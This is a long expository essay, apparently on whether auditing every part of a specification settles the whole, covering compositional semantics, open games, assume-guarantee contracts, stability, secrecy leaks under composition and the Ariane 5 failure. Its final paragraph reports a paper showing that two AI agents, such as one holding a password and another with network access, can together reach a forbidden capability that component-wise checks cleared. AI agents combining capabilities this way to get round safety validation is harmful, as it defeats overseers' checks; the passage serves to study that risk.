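Westerståhl replies that the theorem ignores any structure the language already had. The new grammar may divide sentences in ways that no speaker would recognise. For a specification, this would be like making the town's model compositional by cutting it into pieces no engineer has experience of, instead of into familiar parts such as batteries and lines.

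In 1994 a second theorem left the grammar alone and changed the meanings. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, starts with any meaning function *m* and constructs a new one, *μ*, for which

*μ*(*s*.*t*) = *μ*(*s*)(*μ*(*t*)) and *μ*(*s*)(*s*) = *m*(*s*),

where *s*.*t* is the expression *s* followed by the expression *t*. The new meaning of *s* is a table. One entry stores the old meaning of *s*, so that nothing gets lost. The other entries give, for every expression *t* that can follow *s*, the new meaning of the combination. Zadrozny applies this to the idiom "high seas", which has little to do with height. The table for "high" has one entry for "wall", which gives a tall wall, and another for "seas", which gives the open sea. The meaning of "high seas" now follows from the meanings of its parts, because somebody put it there in advance.

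We can apply the same trick to the battery by keeping capacity as its official meaning and attaching a list of what happens on every grid someone might connect it to. The load on the town's lines then follows from the battery's "meaning", but this doesn't help an auditor.

Westerståhl points out that if such moves are allowed, there is a much shorter proof. Let the new meaning of each expression be the expression paired with its old meaning, *m*′(*a*) = (*a*, *m*(*a*)). No two expressions now have the same meaning, so there are no synonyms whose substitution could change the meaning of a larger expression, and *m*′ is compositional. In engineering terms, each component's meaning now includes its complete design file.

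The critics regard these constructions as cheating. In *Semantic Compositionality*, Pelletier reports an objection by the philosopher Josh Dever, who calls the original meanings "manifest" and the added material "occult". In Zadrozny's construction, the calculation that combines the parts uses only the occult material, so one could change every manifest meaning without affecting the calculation.

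In *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Lappin and Zadrozny defend the construction against the complaint that it gives different meanings to expressions that used to be synonyms. They answer that every compositional assignment must give different meanings to two expressions that behave differently in even one sentence. They also prove that a version of *μ* gives the same meaning to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. Their answer is good, and the two batteries illustrate it. Any compositional description must distinguish the battery that supplies 3 megawatts from the one that supplies 1, even though a person who thinks only of capacity would call them the same.

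The important question, then, is how much one has to add. Zadrozny's example of numbers shows how small the addition can be. If a grammar builds numbers by adding a digit at the end, the new value is ten times the old value plus the digit. If the grammar adds the digit at the front instead, the old value is no longer enough. "7" and "07" both have the value seven, but putting a 1 in front turns them into 17 and 107. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values gives the right answer. Recording one extra figure for each number, its length, solves this. For the battery, too, a power limit and the current charge are enough, whereas a list of all possible grids would be infinite.

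Several people have tried to rule out the useless cases of compositionality. Zadrozny first proposed allowing only certain kinds of meaning function, such as polynomials. His later paper, *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, defines compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle of compositionality. Peter Pagin's proposal, as reported by Pelletier, comes closest to what an auditor needs. Pagin suggested that the rule for combining meanings should be computable, perhaps even by any normal person.

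The combining rule needs some such limit, because a rule can be bizarre even when the parts have ordinary meanings. Pelletier imagines a language in which "my house is large" has its ordinary meaning, but "my house is yellow" means that the speaker's turtle is yellow. If the rule does this consistently, the language is compositional by the usual definition, but an auditor who knew every word would still misread sentences like the second.

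Linguists can reject artificial meanings by appealing to what speakers understand. The designers of a specification language have no speakers to consult and can choose both the grammar and the meanings, so they can always make the language compositional. The difficult requirement in the argument for auditable specifications is that each part, including everything its meaning has to record, be small enough for one expert to understand.

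### Games, where the parts react to each other

Game theory is a hard case for this requirement. Hedges has cited economists' game theory as an example of emergence, but he also helped find a compositional version of it.

Suppose two factories in the town each decide, on a cold evening, whether to cut back their power use or keep running. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. The first number in each cell is the first factory's payoff.

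| | Second cuts back | Second keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **First cuts back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First keeps running** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Here the only equilibrium is for both factories to keep running, although both would do better if both cut back.

Now the town fines a factory 2 if it keeps running while the other cuts back, which lowers its payoff from 3 to 1. An analyst studies each factory separately, assuming that its neighbour keeps running. Each factory gets 1 if it keeps running and 0 if it cuts back, so the analyst writes down "keeps running" for both, as before the fine. But the game now has a second equilibrium in which both factories cut back, since each gets 2 and would get only 1 by switching. The analyst's notes on the parts are the same with and without the fine, but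 the equilibria of the whole game are different, so nobody could compute the equilibria from the notes.

Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, solve the problem by recording more about each part. They call the parts open games. An open game has a set of strategies and three functions:

- The play function turns a strategy and an observation into a move.
- The coplay function works out what payoff the game passes back to whoever moved earlier.
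- The best-response function gives, for every possible context, the strategies that would be best replies to the current ones.

A context is a pair (*x*, *k*), where the observation *x* summarises the past and the function *k* summarises the future by giving the payoff that would follow from each move. For a single player who wants the highest payoff, a strategy is a best response if it picks a move that maximises *k*.

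When two players move at the same time, the rule for combining them builds each player's context from the other's strategy. Suppose both factories plan to cut back. The first factory's context is the column of the table in which the second cuts back. Without the fine, the first factory gets 2 for cutting back and 3 for running, so it changes its plan. With the fine, it gets 2 for cutting back and 1 for running, so it keeps to its plan. The second factory is in the same position, so both cutting back is an equilibrium when there is a fine. Ghani and colleagues prove that for any number of payoff-maximising players who move simultaneously, this procedure finds exactly the Nash equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.

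If the second factory can watch the first before deciding, the first factory's context must include the second's reaction to each of its possible moves. Some wires in diagrams of open games therefore run backwards. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) explains that these wires represent reasoning about what would happen, which flows from the future to the present. It also reports that researchers have extended open games to Bayesian games, in which players lack some information about each other.

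Genovese draws the prisoner's dilemma as three open games, one for each player and one for the payoff table. In that form, the fine changes only the payoff table, so an auditor who has already approved the descriptions of the factories doesn't have to review them again.

The drawback is that the reader must understand how each part would respond to every context, including ones that never occur. For a factory that always takes the highest payoff, one short rule describes every response. Real customers don't follow such a simple rule. If a factory could choose among ten levels of power use, and a modeller graded the payoff of each level from 1 to 10, there would be ten billion contexts. The town's records would cover a tiny fraction of them, and the modeller would have to guess how the factory would respond to the rest.

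The one-line rule also fails when parts combine. The two factories would earn the most in total if both cut back, but without the fine they don't, so an auditor can't treat the pair as one large payoff-maximiser. Ghani and colleagues note that the simplest version of the theory can't even distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from a game in which one player picks from four options, because both have four strategy profiles and one fixed best response. A more elaborate version distinguishes them.

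Open games make it easy to check a proposed equilibrium, because you can check the factories one at a time. Finding all the equilibria may be much harder, since twenty factories with two choices each give 1,048,576 combinations to try.

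## What can an auditor conclude from checking the parts?

If every part of a specification satisfies its contract, and the contracts are compatible, an auditor can conclude that the whole satisfies a contract too. This is a theorem, so it holds for systems of any size, including ones that no single person has read in full. But it covers only the properties included in the contracts, so someone has to choose the contracts well. Two controllers that are stable on their own can be unstable together, and an auditor can't detect this from contracts that leave out how the controllers react to each other.

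### What an auditor no longer has to check

A compositional specification saves reviewers some routine work. Type checking rejects mismatched connections, so reviewers don't have to search through thousands of connections to find them. An engineer can check the battery's equation and limits without knowing anything about the town's factories.

The town can also replace the battery with another that has the same equation and limits, and every earlier conclusion about the load on the lines still holds. The new battery may catch fire more easily, but the model has no variable for fire, so its conclusions don't cover that risk.

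Contracts also limit how much has to be rechecked after a change. Suppose the rest of the model relies on the battery only to supply 2 megawatts for an hour on a cold evening. If the battery ages and holds only 6 megawatt-hours, it can still do this, so only its engineer has to check the change. If the capacity falls to 1.5 megawatt-hours, the battery no longer meets the contract, and everyone who relied on the contract has to recheck their work.

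### Where to divide the system

How far a change spreads depends on where the designers divided the system. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for the same small program, which prints an index. The program makes a copy of each line for every word in it, rotates each copy so that a different word comes first, and prints all the copies in alphabetical order.

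In the conventional design, each module carries out one step: reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them or printing them. The modules share tables in the computer's memory, so they all depend on how those tables are laid out. In Parnas's own design, each module hides a decision that somebody may later want to change. One module stores the lines, for example, and will supply the third character of the second word of line 5 on request. No other module depends on how it stores them. Parnas then considers what would happen if the designers changed their minds about five things:

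| Decision that changes | Modules affected if each is a step | Modules affected if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of rotated lines, not full copies | Rotating, sorting and printing | Rotating |
| Sorting everything in advance | Sorting and printing | Sorting |

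Both designs are modular, with well-defined interfaces, and Parnas notes that they could produce identical finished programs. But if the way characters are packed changed, an auditor would have to reread all of the first design. A grid model whose forecasting, scheduling and reporting modules all read one shared table would have the same weakness, even if every entry in the table had a type.

The table is good evidence about changes, since anyone can work it out from the two designs. The evidence about understanding is weaker. Parnas writes that the first design makes sense only as a whole, and calls it his "subjective judgment" that the second does not have this problem. The example program is also tiny, and a good programmer could write it in a week or two.

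Parnas found a mistake in his own design, too. The rotating module's interface fixed the order of the rotated lines, although the other modules didn't need this. That ruled out a version that produces the lines already sorted. An unnecessary guarantee excludes some replacements and gives other parts one more thing to depend on, even though it looks harmless to a reviewer.

Parnas also expected his design to run slowly unless software merged the modules into more efficient code, in which the original divisions might no longer be visible. If a specification were merged this way, the merging software would become part of the trusted base, as an auditing interface does.

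### How contracts combine

Most parts behave well only in suitable surroundings. The battery can keep the load down on an ordinary cold evening, but it couldn't if demand stayed at 12 megawatts for a week. Assume-guarantee reasoning handles this by making the surroundings part of the claim. The simplest version, which *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) sets out, concerns two components, *M*₁ and *M*₂, and a property *P* that they should have together. Someone proposes an assumption *A*, which is a description, usually a simple one, of what *M*₂ might do. Two checks follow:

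1. *M*₁ ∥ *A* ⊨ *P*. When *M*₁ runs alongside anything that *A* allows, *P* holds.
2. *M*₂ ⊑ *A*. Everything that *M*₂ can do is something that *A* allows.

If both checks succeed, then *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⊨ *P*, meaning that *P* holds when the two real components run together. This follows because *A* allows everything *M*₂ does, and the first check covered everything *A* allows.

In the town example, let *P* be the property that the load stays at or below 10 megawatts throughout the evening. *M*₁ consists of the lines, the battery and a controller that starts the evening with at least 2 megawatt-hours in the battery and uses it to supply any demand above 10 megawatts. *M*₂ is a model of the customers and may be very complicated. The assumption *A* is that demand never exceeds 12 megawatts and is above 10 for at most an hour each evening.

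The first check is arithmetic. The battery has to supply at most 2 megawatts for an hour, which is within its 3-megawatt limit and uses no more than the 2 megawatt-hours it holds. Someone who knows the town's customers has to do the second check. The two reviewers have to agree on the sentence that states *A*, but neither has to read the other's model. If electric cars later push the evening peak to 13 megawatts, the second check fails but the first is still correct, so the town knows which work to redo.

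Finding *A* is the difficult part, because it has to allow everything the customers might do yet exclude everything the battery can't handle. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried the method on large verification problems and found that success "depends critically" on constructing suitable simplified versions of the parts.

### Parts that rely on each other

In the rule above, the claim about the battery relies on the customers, but not the reverse. Circular contracts, where each relies on the other, need more care. Suppose two factories each have a contract to cut back their power use if the other does. If neither cuts back, neither has broken its contract, because the condition in each contract is false. An auditor therefore can't use each guarantee to satisfy the other's assumption and conclude that both factories cut back.

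One remedy is to make each promise depend only on what happened earlier. Each factory promises to cut back in the first five-minute interval, and in every later interval if the other cut back in the one before. Both then cut back in the first interval, so both cut back in the second, and so on for every interval after that. This works for claims that something bad never happens, but not for claims that something good eventually happens. If each factory's contract after a blackout is to restart once the other has restarted, both can stay closed forever without breaking a contract.

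Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general rule that has this ordering built in. In the machines they consider, the output depends only on the current state, and an input can affect only what the state does next. For each part, the auditor picks a set of safe states and checks two statements:

- If the state is safe and the input satisfies the assumption, the next state is safe.
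- If the state is safe, the output satisfies the guarantee.

The auditor must check the wiring diagram separately. The parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee of the whole. If all these checks succeed and every part starts in a safe state, the whole system stays safe for as long as the outside world satisfies the assumption. The whole then has a contract of the same form as its parts, so engineers can use it as a part of a larger system.

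This comes close to proving the sufficiency claim, that auditing every part and every connection amounts to auditing the whole. However, the proof covers only properties written as contracts, and some properties do not show up in any local check.

Under a second rule from Capucci and Myers, a certificate for a coarse model of the battery carries over to a detailed model if the coarse model correctly simulates the detailed one. An auditor could therefore read mostly the coarse model, as long as someone has checked the simplification.

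### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Suppose the town buys a second battery with its own controller. Let *x* be the difference between the first battery's output and its target, in megawatts, and let *y* be the same for the second battery. Each controller halves its own error at every step, but also reacts to the other battery's error:

*x*′ = 0.5*x* + *cy* and *y*′ = 0.5*y* + *cx*.

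The prime marks the value at the next step, and *c* is the strength of the reaction. An engineer who tests either controller alone, with the other error at zero, sees an error of 0.1 shrink to 0.05, then 0.025, and so on, whatever the value of *c*. The types also match, since both errors are in megawatts.

Adding the two equations shows that the sum *x* + *y* is multiplied by 0.5 + *c* at every step, and subtracting them shows that the difference *x* − *y* is multiplied by 0.5 − *c*. These two multipliers are the eigenvalues of the pair, and the errors shrink to zero only if both are between −1 and 1.

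With *c* = 0.4, the larger multiplier is 0.9. If both errors start at 0.1 megawatts, they fall below 0.01 after 22 steps. With *c* = 0.6, the larger multiplier is 1.1, and the same errors grow past 1 megawatt after 25 steps, or about two hours if each step takes five minutes.

"Stable alone" is therefore too weak a contract, because it is true of the controllers in both cases and doesn't specify how strongly a controller responds to its neighbour. An engineer can measure this response by holding *y* at 1 and letting the first controller run. The error *x* approaches the value that satisfies *x* = 0.5*x* + *c*, which is 2*c*. No other input between −1 and 1 can push *x* further in the long run, because the effect of each past input halves at every step, and *c* + *c*/2 + *c*/4 + … = 2*c*. So 2*c* bounds the controller's amplification, and the engineer can find it without seeing the other controller.

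A stronger contract states this bound, and the auditor of the connection multiplies the two bounds. With *c* = 0.4, each controller amplifies by at most 0.8, and the product is 0.64. A disturbance that goes round the loop comes back at less than two thirds of its size, so it dies out. With *c* = 0.6, the bounds are 1.2 and the product is 1.44, so the test fails. In general, a loop of stable parts is stable if the product of their amplifications is below 1, a result control engineers call the small-gain theorem.

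Failing the test doesn't prove that a system is unstable. Suppose *c* is 0.6 but the second controller reacts in the opposite direction, so that *y*′ = 0.5*y* − 0.6*x*. The amplification bounds are still 1.2 and their product is still 1.44, but the reactions now oppose each other, and the errors shrink to about 0.78 times their previous size at each step. The auditor rejects this safe pair because the contract includes only the size of each reaction, not its direction. A more detailed contract would allow the auditor to accept the pair, but it would take longer to read.

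Capucci and Myers use a different method to show stability, based on Lyapunov functions. Each part has a score that is zero at its target and positive everywhere else. Without outside input, the score falls, and the contract limits how much an input can raise it. When engineers connect two parts, one part's output raises the other's score, which offsets some of the fall. Capucci and Myers call this offset the slack. Slacks add up as engineers add connections, and the auditor has to check that the total is smaller than the fall.

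The two controllers illustrate this roughly. If the pair's score is |*x*| + |*y*|, the controllers remove half of it at each step, and the connections add back at most *c* times the score. With *c* = 0.4, the connections add back less than the controllers remove, so the pair still settles. With *c* = 0.6, the connections can add back more than the controllers remove.

The paper itself deals with continuous change, and its worked example joins two systems in a chain, where the first affects the second but not the other way round. It does not derive the product test for loops. Capucci and Myers leave practical software to future work and hope to extend the method to supermartingales, the type of risk score used in the battery's certificate.

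### Adding up small risks

So far every contract has held with certainty, whereas a safety specification usually allows a small probability of failure. These probabilities combine by addition. Suppose the specification for a region's grid has 200 parts, and each part breaks its contract on a given day with probability at most one in a million. If the whole can fail only when some part breaks its contract, then

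*P*(the whole fails) ≤ 200 × 0.000001 = 0.0002,

or 2 in 10,000. That is twice the limit that the town set for its lines, so 200 parts could each pass a strict-looking audit and still leave the whole without an adequate guarantee. To meet the limit, each part would need a bound of 5 in ten million.

The sum is valid whether or not the failures are independent. If they are, it is almost exact. If all 200 contracts could only break together, in a single cold snap, the true risk is at most one in a million, and the sum greatly overstates it. The sum is also valid when contracts rely on each other, provided that they avoid the circular trap. Each part's bound only needs to cover the days when the other parts have kept their contracts so far, because some part must be the first to break its contract before the whole can fail.

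Multiplying risks is much more dangerous because it assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose two backup batteries each fail on at most one day in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on at most one day in a million. But a cold snap could easily stop both batteries, so from the two separate bounds an auditor can conclude only that both fail together on at most one day in 1,000.

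### How much work does splitting save?

The best-known test of whether several small checks take less work than one large one produced disappointing results. It concerned model checkers, programs that search all the states a system can reach for one that breaks a given rule. Adding a component can multiply the number of states, so there is a strong reason to check one piece at a time.

For a long time people had to write the assumptions by hand, which made a broad comparison impractical. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes software that writes them automatically. A learning algorithm proposes a rough assumption, then refines it using counterexamples from the checks.

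Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, used this kind of automation to compare divided checking with checking the whole system. For each system and property, they tried every way of dividing the system in two, using two different verification tools. A system of ten tasks, for example, has 511 such divisions. They then enlarged the systems by adding more copies of repeated tasks. Divided checking could handle larger systems than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and even then the systems were "only a few sizes larger". Cobleigh had helped to develop the learning method, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it.

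One likely reason is that the assumption has to include everything about one half that matters to the other. If the halves interact a lot, the assumption may be about as complicated as the half it replaces. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* reports that learned assumptions are often much smaller than the component, and the method should help in those cases.

Later results are mixed but more encouraging. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012), which covers systems with random behaviour, reports that whole-system checking did better on a client-server example. On two other examples, divided checking used much less time and memory, and whole-system checking sometimes ran out of one or the other. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) reports that divided checking handled systems of "distinctly higher complexity" in experiments with models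 of factory robots.

In *Recomposition* (2024), Dardik, Porter and Kang respond to Cobleigh and colleagues by focusing on how to choose the parts. Their tool breaks a specification into small components and regroups them before checking. It uses the components' combined behaviour instead of contracts. They compared it with TLC, a well-known model checker, on 33 specifications of protocols for networked computers, giving each tool four processing threads and ten minutes per specification. The new tool finished 32 and TLC finished 24. TLC was faster on 14, the new tool on 11, and they tied on eight.

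Regrouping sometimes made checking much faster. In two-phase commit, a manager makes sure that several databases either all accept a change or all abandon it. With nine databases and a single thread, TLC searched 10.3 million states in nearly ten minutes. The new tool, using a grouping that Dardik and colleagues chose by hand, needed about 145,000 states and 19 seconds.

In the four-thread comparison, the tool tried four strategies at once, including giving TLC the undivided system. That strategy was the fastest for 18 of the 32 specifications it finished. Dardik and colleagues show that dividing a system well can save a lot of work, but that checking the whole system is often faster.

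The parts that are most efficient for a computer to check may also look odd to people. For two-phase commit, the tool first split the manager, a single machine, into two components, one for each of its variables. But when people chose the groupings, the tool could stop early on eight specifications because the components it had already examined ruled out any violation. This would be very useful in an audit, because reviewers could skip any part that doesn't affect the property they are checking.

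*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) uses contracts to study two protocols. For two-phase commit, software took 34.82 seconds to find the main formula for a proof of the whole system. The slowest of the three parts took 30.43 seconds, and all three would have taken 52 seconds one after another, so dividing the work saved time only if the parts ran in parallel.

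The second protocol, used at the company MongoDB, keeps copies of a database consistent. The software failed to find formulas for the whole system and for two of the three parts, so Dardik and Kang constructed them by hand. The proof for the whole has 1,686 steps, while the proofs for the parts have 61, 123 and 188, or 372 in total.

An auditor can leave proofs to a machine, so the length of a proof matters less than the length and clarity of what people have to read. In Dardik and Kang's example from two-phase commit, a database that has reported it is ready can no longer back out on its own. The formula for this rule uses variables from all three components in the proof for the whole system, but only the database's own state and actions in the divided proof. The second version looks easier to review, although only experiments on readers could show whether people find more mistakes this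 way. Dardik and Kang chose the divisions and wrote the contracts by hand, and either would be hard to do without understanding the whole protocol well.

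## When does checking every part fail to settle the whole?

Auditors can approve every part and every connection of a specification and still miss a fault in the whole, because the theorems about contracts cover only what is written in the contracts. The description of a part may leave out behaviour that matters only once another part is attached. Connecting two systems can also destroy some properties, such as secrecy. A richer description of the parts would usually have prevented the problem, but it is hard to know what to add without thinking about the whole.

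### A route that neither network contains

Suppose the town wants to be sure that an intruder can't get from its public website to the battery's controls. The town has an office network, A, and a plant network, B, which share three machines called m₁, m₂ and m₃. The website, *l*, belongs to the office network, and the battery's controls, *r*, belong to the plant network. All the links are one-way:

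- A has a link from *l* to m₁ and another from m₂ to m₃.
- B has a link from m₁ to m₂ and another from m₃ to *r*.

An intruder can get from the website, *l*, to the battery, *r*, by going from *l* to m₁ in A, on to m₂ in B, back through A to m₃, and then through B to *r*. Auditing A and B separately misses this route. The auditor of A asks which shared machines an intruder can reach from the website, and correctly answers m₁. The auditor of B asks which shared machines lead to the battery, and correctly answers m₃. The two reports show no route from m₁ to m₃, so the battery looks safe.

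The auditors assumed that a route crosses each network once, from left to right. Each auditor can fix this by recording every route between any two boundary points, counting the website and the battery's controls as boundary points. A's report then includes the link from m₂ to m₃, B's includes the link from m₁ to m₂, and anyone can join the four pieces into the full route. This always works for routes, because every route through the whole is a series of stretches inside one network or the other, each starting and ending at a boundary point.

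This makes the interface larger. The auditor of A originally had three questions to answer, one for each shared machine. With four boundary points, there are 12 ordered pairs to check. If the networks shared 100 machines, the number of questions would rise from 100 to 10,100. Answering them may still be much less work than reading a full map of both networks, but it is a lot for someone who expected a short summary.

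### Composition that works in one direction

Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Obstructions to Compositionality*, use two networks like these to study partial failures of composition. Let *R*(A) be the left-to-right routes through A, and let • stand for joining routes that meet at a shared machine. Then

*R*(A) • *R*(B) ⊆ *R*(A ∘ B).

Every route that the auditors find by combining their reports is real, but the whole may have routes they miss. In the town's case, the combined reports contain no routes, but the whole contains one from *l* to *r*. Category theorists call a map with this one-way relationship a lax functor. If the combined reports always match the whole, the functor is strong and the property is fully compositional. If the relationship runs the other way, the functor is oplax.

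With a lax map, an auditor can use the combined reports to prove that a danger exists, but not to rule one out. If the reports instead contained every real route and perhaps some false ones, a report with no routes would prove the battery safe. The amplification bounds for the town's two controllers erred in this safer direction, since they rejected a stable pair but would never have accepted an unstable one.

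Puca and colleagues classify the obstructions that stop a lax functor from being strong. One kind occurs when the whole has something that the parts don't yield, such as the missing route. Another occurs when different descriptions of the parts combine into the same whole, so that nobody can work out the parts from the whole. They also show how obstructions change when someone modifies a part. If the town merges m₁ and m₃ into one machine on the office side, the auditor of A reports that the website leads to both, and the combined reports now reveal the route to the battery. This lets the town see the danger but doesn't make it any safer.

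It is less clear how much this helps in practice. *Algorithmic and Extremal Obstructions Through the Language of Cohomology* (2024) remarks that measuring a failure of compositionality may seem of little practical use without general methods for fixing it. Auditors face a further difficulty because, to compute the obstruction in the town's networks, they have to know the routes through the whole, which they were trying to avoid working out.

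Some wholes don't divide into separate parts. In quantum mechanics, two particles can share a state that no pair of separate states describes, and Puca and colleagues treat this as a benefit because it makes entanglement possible. Smithe (2024) makes a similar point about systems in general in *Structured Active Inference*. Two systems with separate interfaces always form one system with a joint interface, but not every system with a joint interface splits into two. For example, if two batteries follow the same hidden random signal and each draws 3 megawatts half the time, they draw 6 megawatts together half the time, whereas independent batteries would do so only a quarter of the time. Separate descriptions of the two batteries can't include this correlation.

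### Two systems that keep a secret alone and leak it together

People who build secure computers have worried about this for decades. *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a US government report, refers to "the composition problem", which is how to determine a system's security from the properties of its components.

*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives a definition of security that requires whatever a public observer sees to be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs. Daryl McCullough, who co-wrote the report, had shown in the late 1980s that two systems can each satisfy this definition and still leak secrets when they are connected.

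In a version of McCullough's example, two control centres, East and West, exchange confidential messages. East also receives confidential orders from a factory. To hide how busy it is, each centre sends the other a random number of dummy messages, equally likely to be odd or even. At midnight, each centre publishes whether the total number of confidential messages it sent and received was odd or even.

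An observer can't learn anything about the factory from East's figure alone. If it is "odd", the factory may have sent no orders alongside an odd number of other messages, or one order alongside an even number. For the same reason, an observer can't tell from West's figure alone what West received. But once the centres are connected, both count every dummy message, one as sent and the other as received, while only one counts the factory's orders. The two published figures therefore differ exactly when the number of orders is odd, so anyone who sees them differ knows that the factory sent at least one order.

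McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains why secrecy behaves differently from most requirements when systems are connected. The rule that the load on the town's lines never exceeds 10 megawatts applies separately to each run of the system, meaning each possible history. Connecting two systems leaves only the runs in which what one sends matches what the other receives. Removing the other runs can't break the rule, because every run that remains still obeys it.

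Secrecy, by contrast, requires certain histories to exist. For every history in which the factory sends an order, there must be another that looks the same to the public and contains no order. East on its own has such histories. Once East and West are connected, no history without orders has "odd" from East and "even" from West, because the two centres must agree on the number of dummy messages.

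Engineers can destroy secrecy in the same way without connecting anything when they turn a loose specification into a detailed design, because the design usually allows fewer runs. McLean gives the example of a system that allows every combination of secret input and public output, so the output reveals nothing. A stricter version that always copies the secret input to the public output has only runs that the first system allowed, yet it leaks everything. An auditor who approves a coarse model for overloads can rely on a correct detailed version, as in the method of Capucci and Myers, but approving a coarse model for secrecy gives no such assurance.

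### When secrecy does survive

The leak requires the loop between East and West. If West sent its dummy messages to a third site instead of back to East, West's figure would depend on random messages that East never counted, and comparing the figures would reveal nothing. McCullough conjectured that connecting systems without feedback always preserves the security property non-interference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved this, and also showed how to connect systems with feedback while preserving the property.

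Other definitions of secrecy survive feedback without special precautions. McLean compares several of them when two systems with the same property are connected:

| Property | What it requires | In a one-way chain | In a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized noninterference | If secret inputs change, the public view can stay the same once secret outputs adjust | Survives | Can fail |
| Noninference | Removing all secret events from a run leaves a possible run | Survives | Survives |
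| Separability | Any secret history can occur with any public history | Survives | Survives |

McCullough devised another property, restrictiveness, that still holds after general connection. Brackin and colleagues based their modelling tools on it so that engineers could build large secure systems from small verified ones. This aim applies the sufficiency claim to secrets.

The stronger properties exclude some harmless systems. Suppose a centre copies every public meter reading into a confidential archive. The public learns nothing from this, but the centre fails both noninference and separability, because its secret events depend on public ones. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, describe a "perfect security property" that allows the archive. They prove that this property survives composition and that any weaker property lets some secret information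 reach the public.

In *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, Mantel (2002) introduces a security property weaker than one already known to be composable, and proves that composition preserves it too. Mantel also shows that composition can give the whole system a security property that nobody proved for its parts. For example, most of these properties hold if the secret components have no physical connection to the public ones. An auditor who rejects a component for lacking one of these properties may therefore be rejecting a safe system.

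All these definitions cover which histories are possible, but not how likely they are. A centre that published "odd" on 99 percent of days with orders and on 1 percent of days without could pass, even though its readers would soon learn to guess from the figure whether there were orders. Practical tools also tend to enforce weaker conditions. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that the condition enforced by tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner can fail when two secure programs run side by side and each gets a fair turn.

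### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The unit that measured the rocket's motion reused software from Ariane 4. One calculation converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. The number had always stayed small enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

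According to the official inquiry, engineers had known that seven such conversions could fail. They protected four and left three, including this one, unprotected because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, but the unit's requirements did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. The calculation wasn't needed after Ariane 5 lifted off.

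A type check would have passed the connection between the rocket and the unit, and the unit shut down after an error, as its specification required. But the unit's design relied on an assumption about how fast the rocket would gain speed. The interface did not state that assumption, and nobody checked whether the new rocket satisfied it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents like this are typical of complex systems and that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can test how reliable a valve is, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing what the rest of the plant does. A system can cause an accident even when every part works as specified.

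Leveson's method therefore starts with the accidents people want to prevent and works down to the parts. For each command a controller can give, analysts ask whether harm could follow from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. For the town's battery, "charge" is dangerous at six on a cold evening, and "discharge" is dangerous if the controller stops it at half past six while demand is still high. Analysts could not learn either fact by studying the battery alone. Leveson also counts operators, managers and regulators as parts of the system, and their behaviour tends to drift over the years in ways that no contract describes.

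Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact. This sense is looser than Hedges's and includes properties that can be calculated from the parts and their connections, such as the load on the town's lines. A compositional audit of the load is therefore compatible with Leveson's view. But the view is a good reason not to let specialists choose their contracts separately, because what belongs in the battery's contract depends on which accidents the town wants to prevent.

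### Would richer contracts have caught these cases?

Defenders of the sufficiency claim can correctly reply that each of these failures involved an inadequate contract. That reply fully answers the case of the two networks, because a report of all routes between boundary points is enough, whatever the networks look like inside.

It also works for the control centres. If the town requires noninference, East fails its own audit before anyone connects it to West, because it can't publish "odd" on a day without confidential messages. The town would have to give up the odd-or-even figures, which would have been harmless with a different neighbour, but that seems reasonable for the sake of secrecy.

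Ariane 5 is a harder case. If the interface had stated the largest value that the conversion could handle, it would have shown engineers the problem. But they had already examined this conversion and decided that it needed no protection, and someone would still have had to compare the value with the new rocket's trajectory. That comparison is easy once you know that it matters, but an interface could mention any number of other things, such as temperature, vibration or the order in which signals arrive. Mathematicians can prove that a list of routes is complete, but there is no similar proof for a list of the assumptions behind flight software.

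Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, attributes failures in component-based systems mostly to unintended or incorrect interactions. Rushby recommends partitioning to prevent unintended interactions, so that components interact only where designers meant them to. For intended interactions, software can explore a very abstract design and help people find the assumptions each part needs. This looks like the most promising way to get richer contracts without relying on hindsight. However, people still guide the search, and it can find only assumptions about things the abstract design includes.

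*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents that can't reach a forbidden capability alone may be able to reach it together if some step requires two capabilities at once. For example, one agent might know the password for the battery's controls while another has a connection to the plant network. The paper concludes that no architecture that validates components individually and then combines them has a formal guarantee of safety, and that better component design can't fix this.

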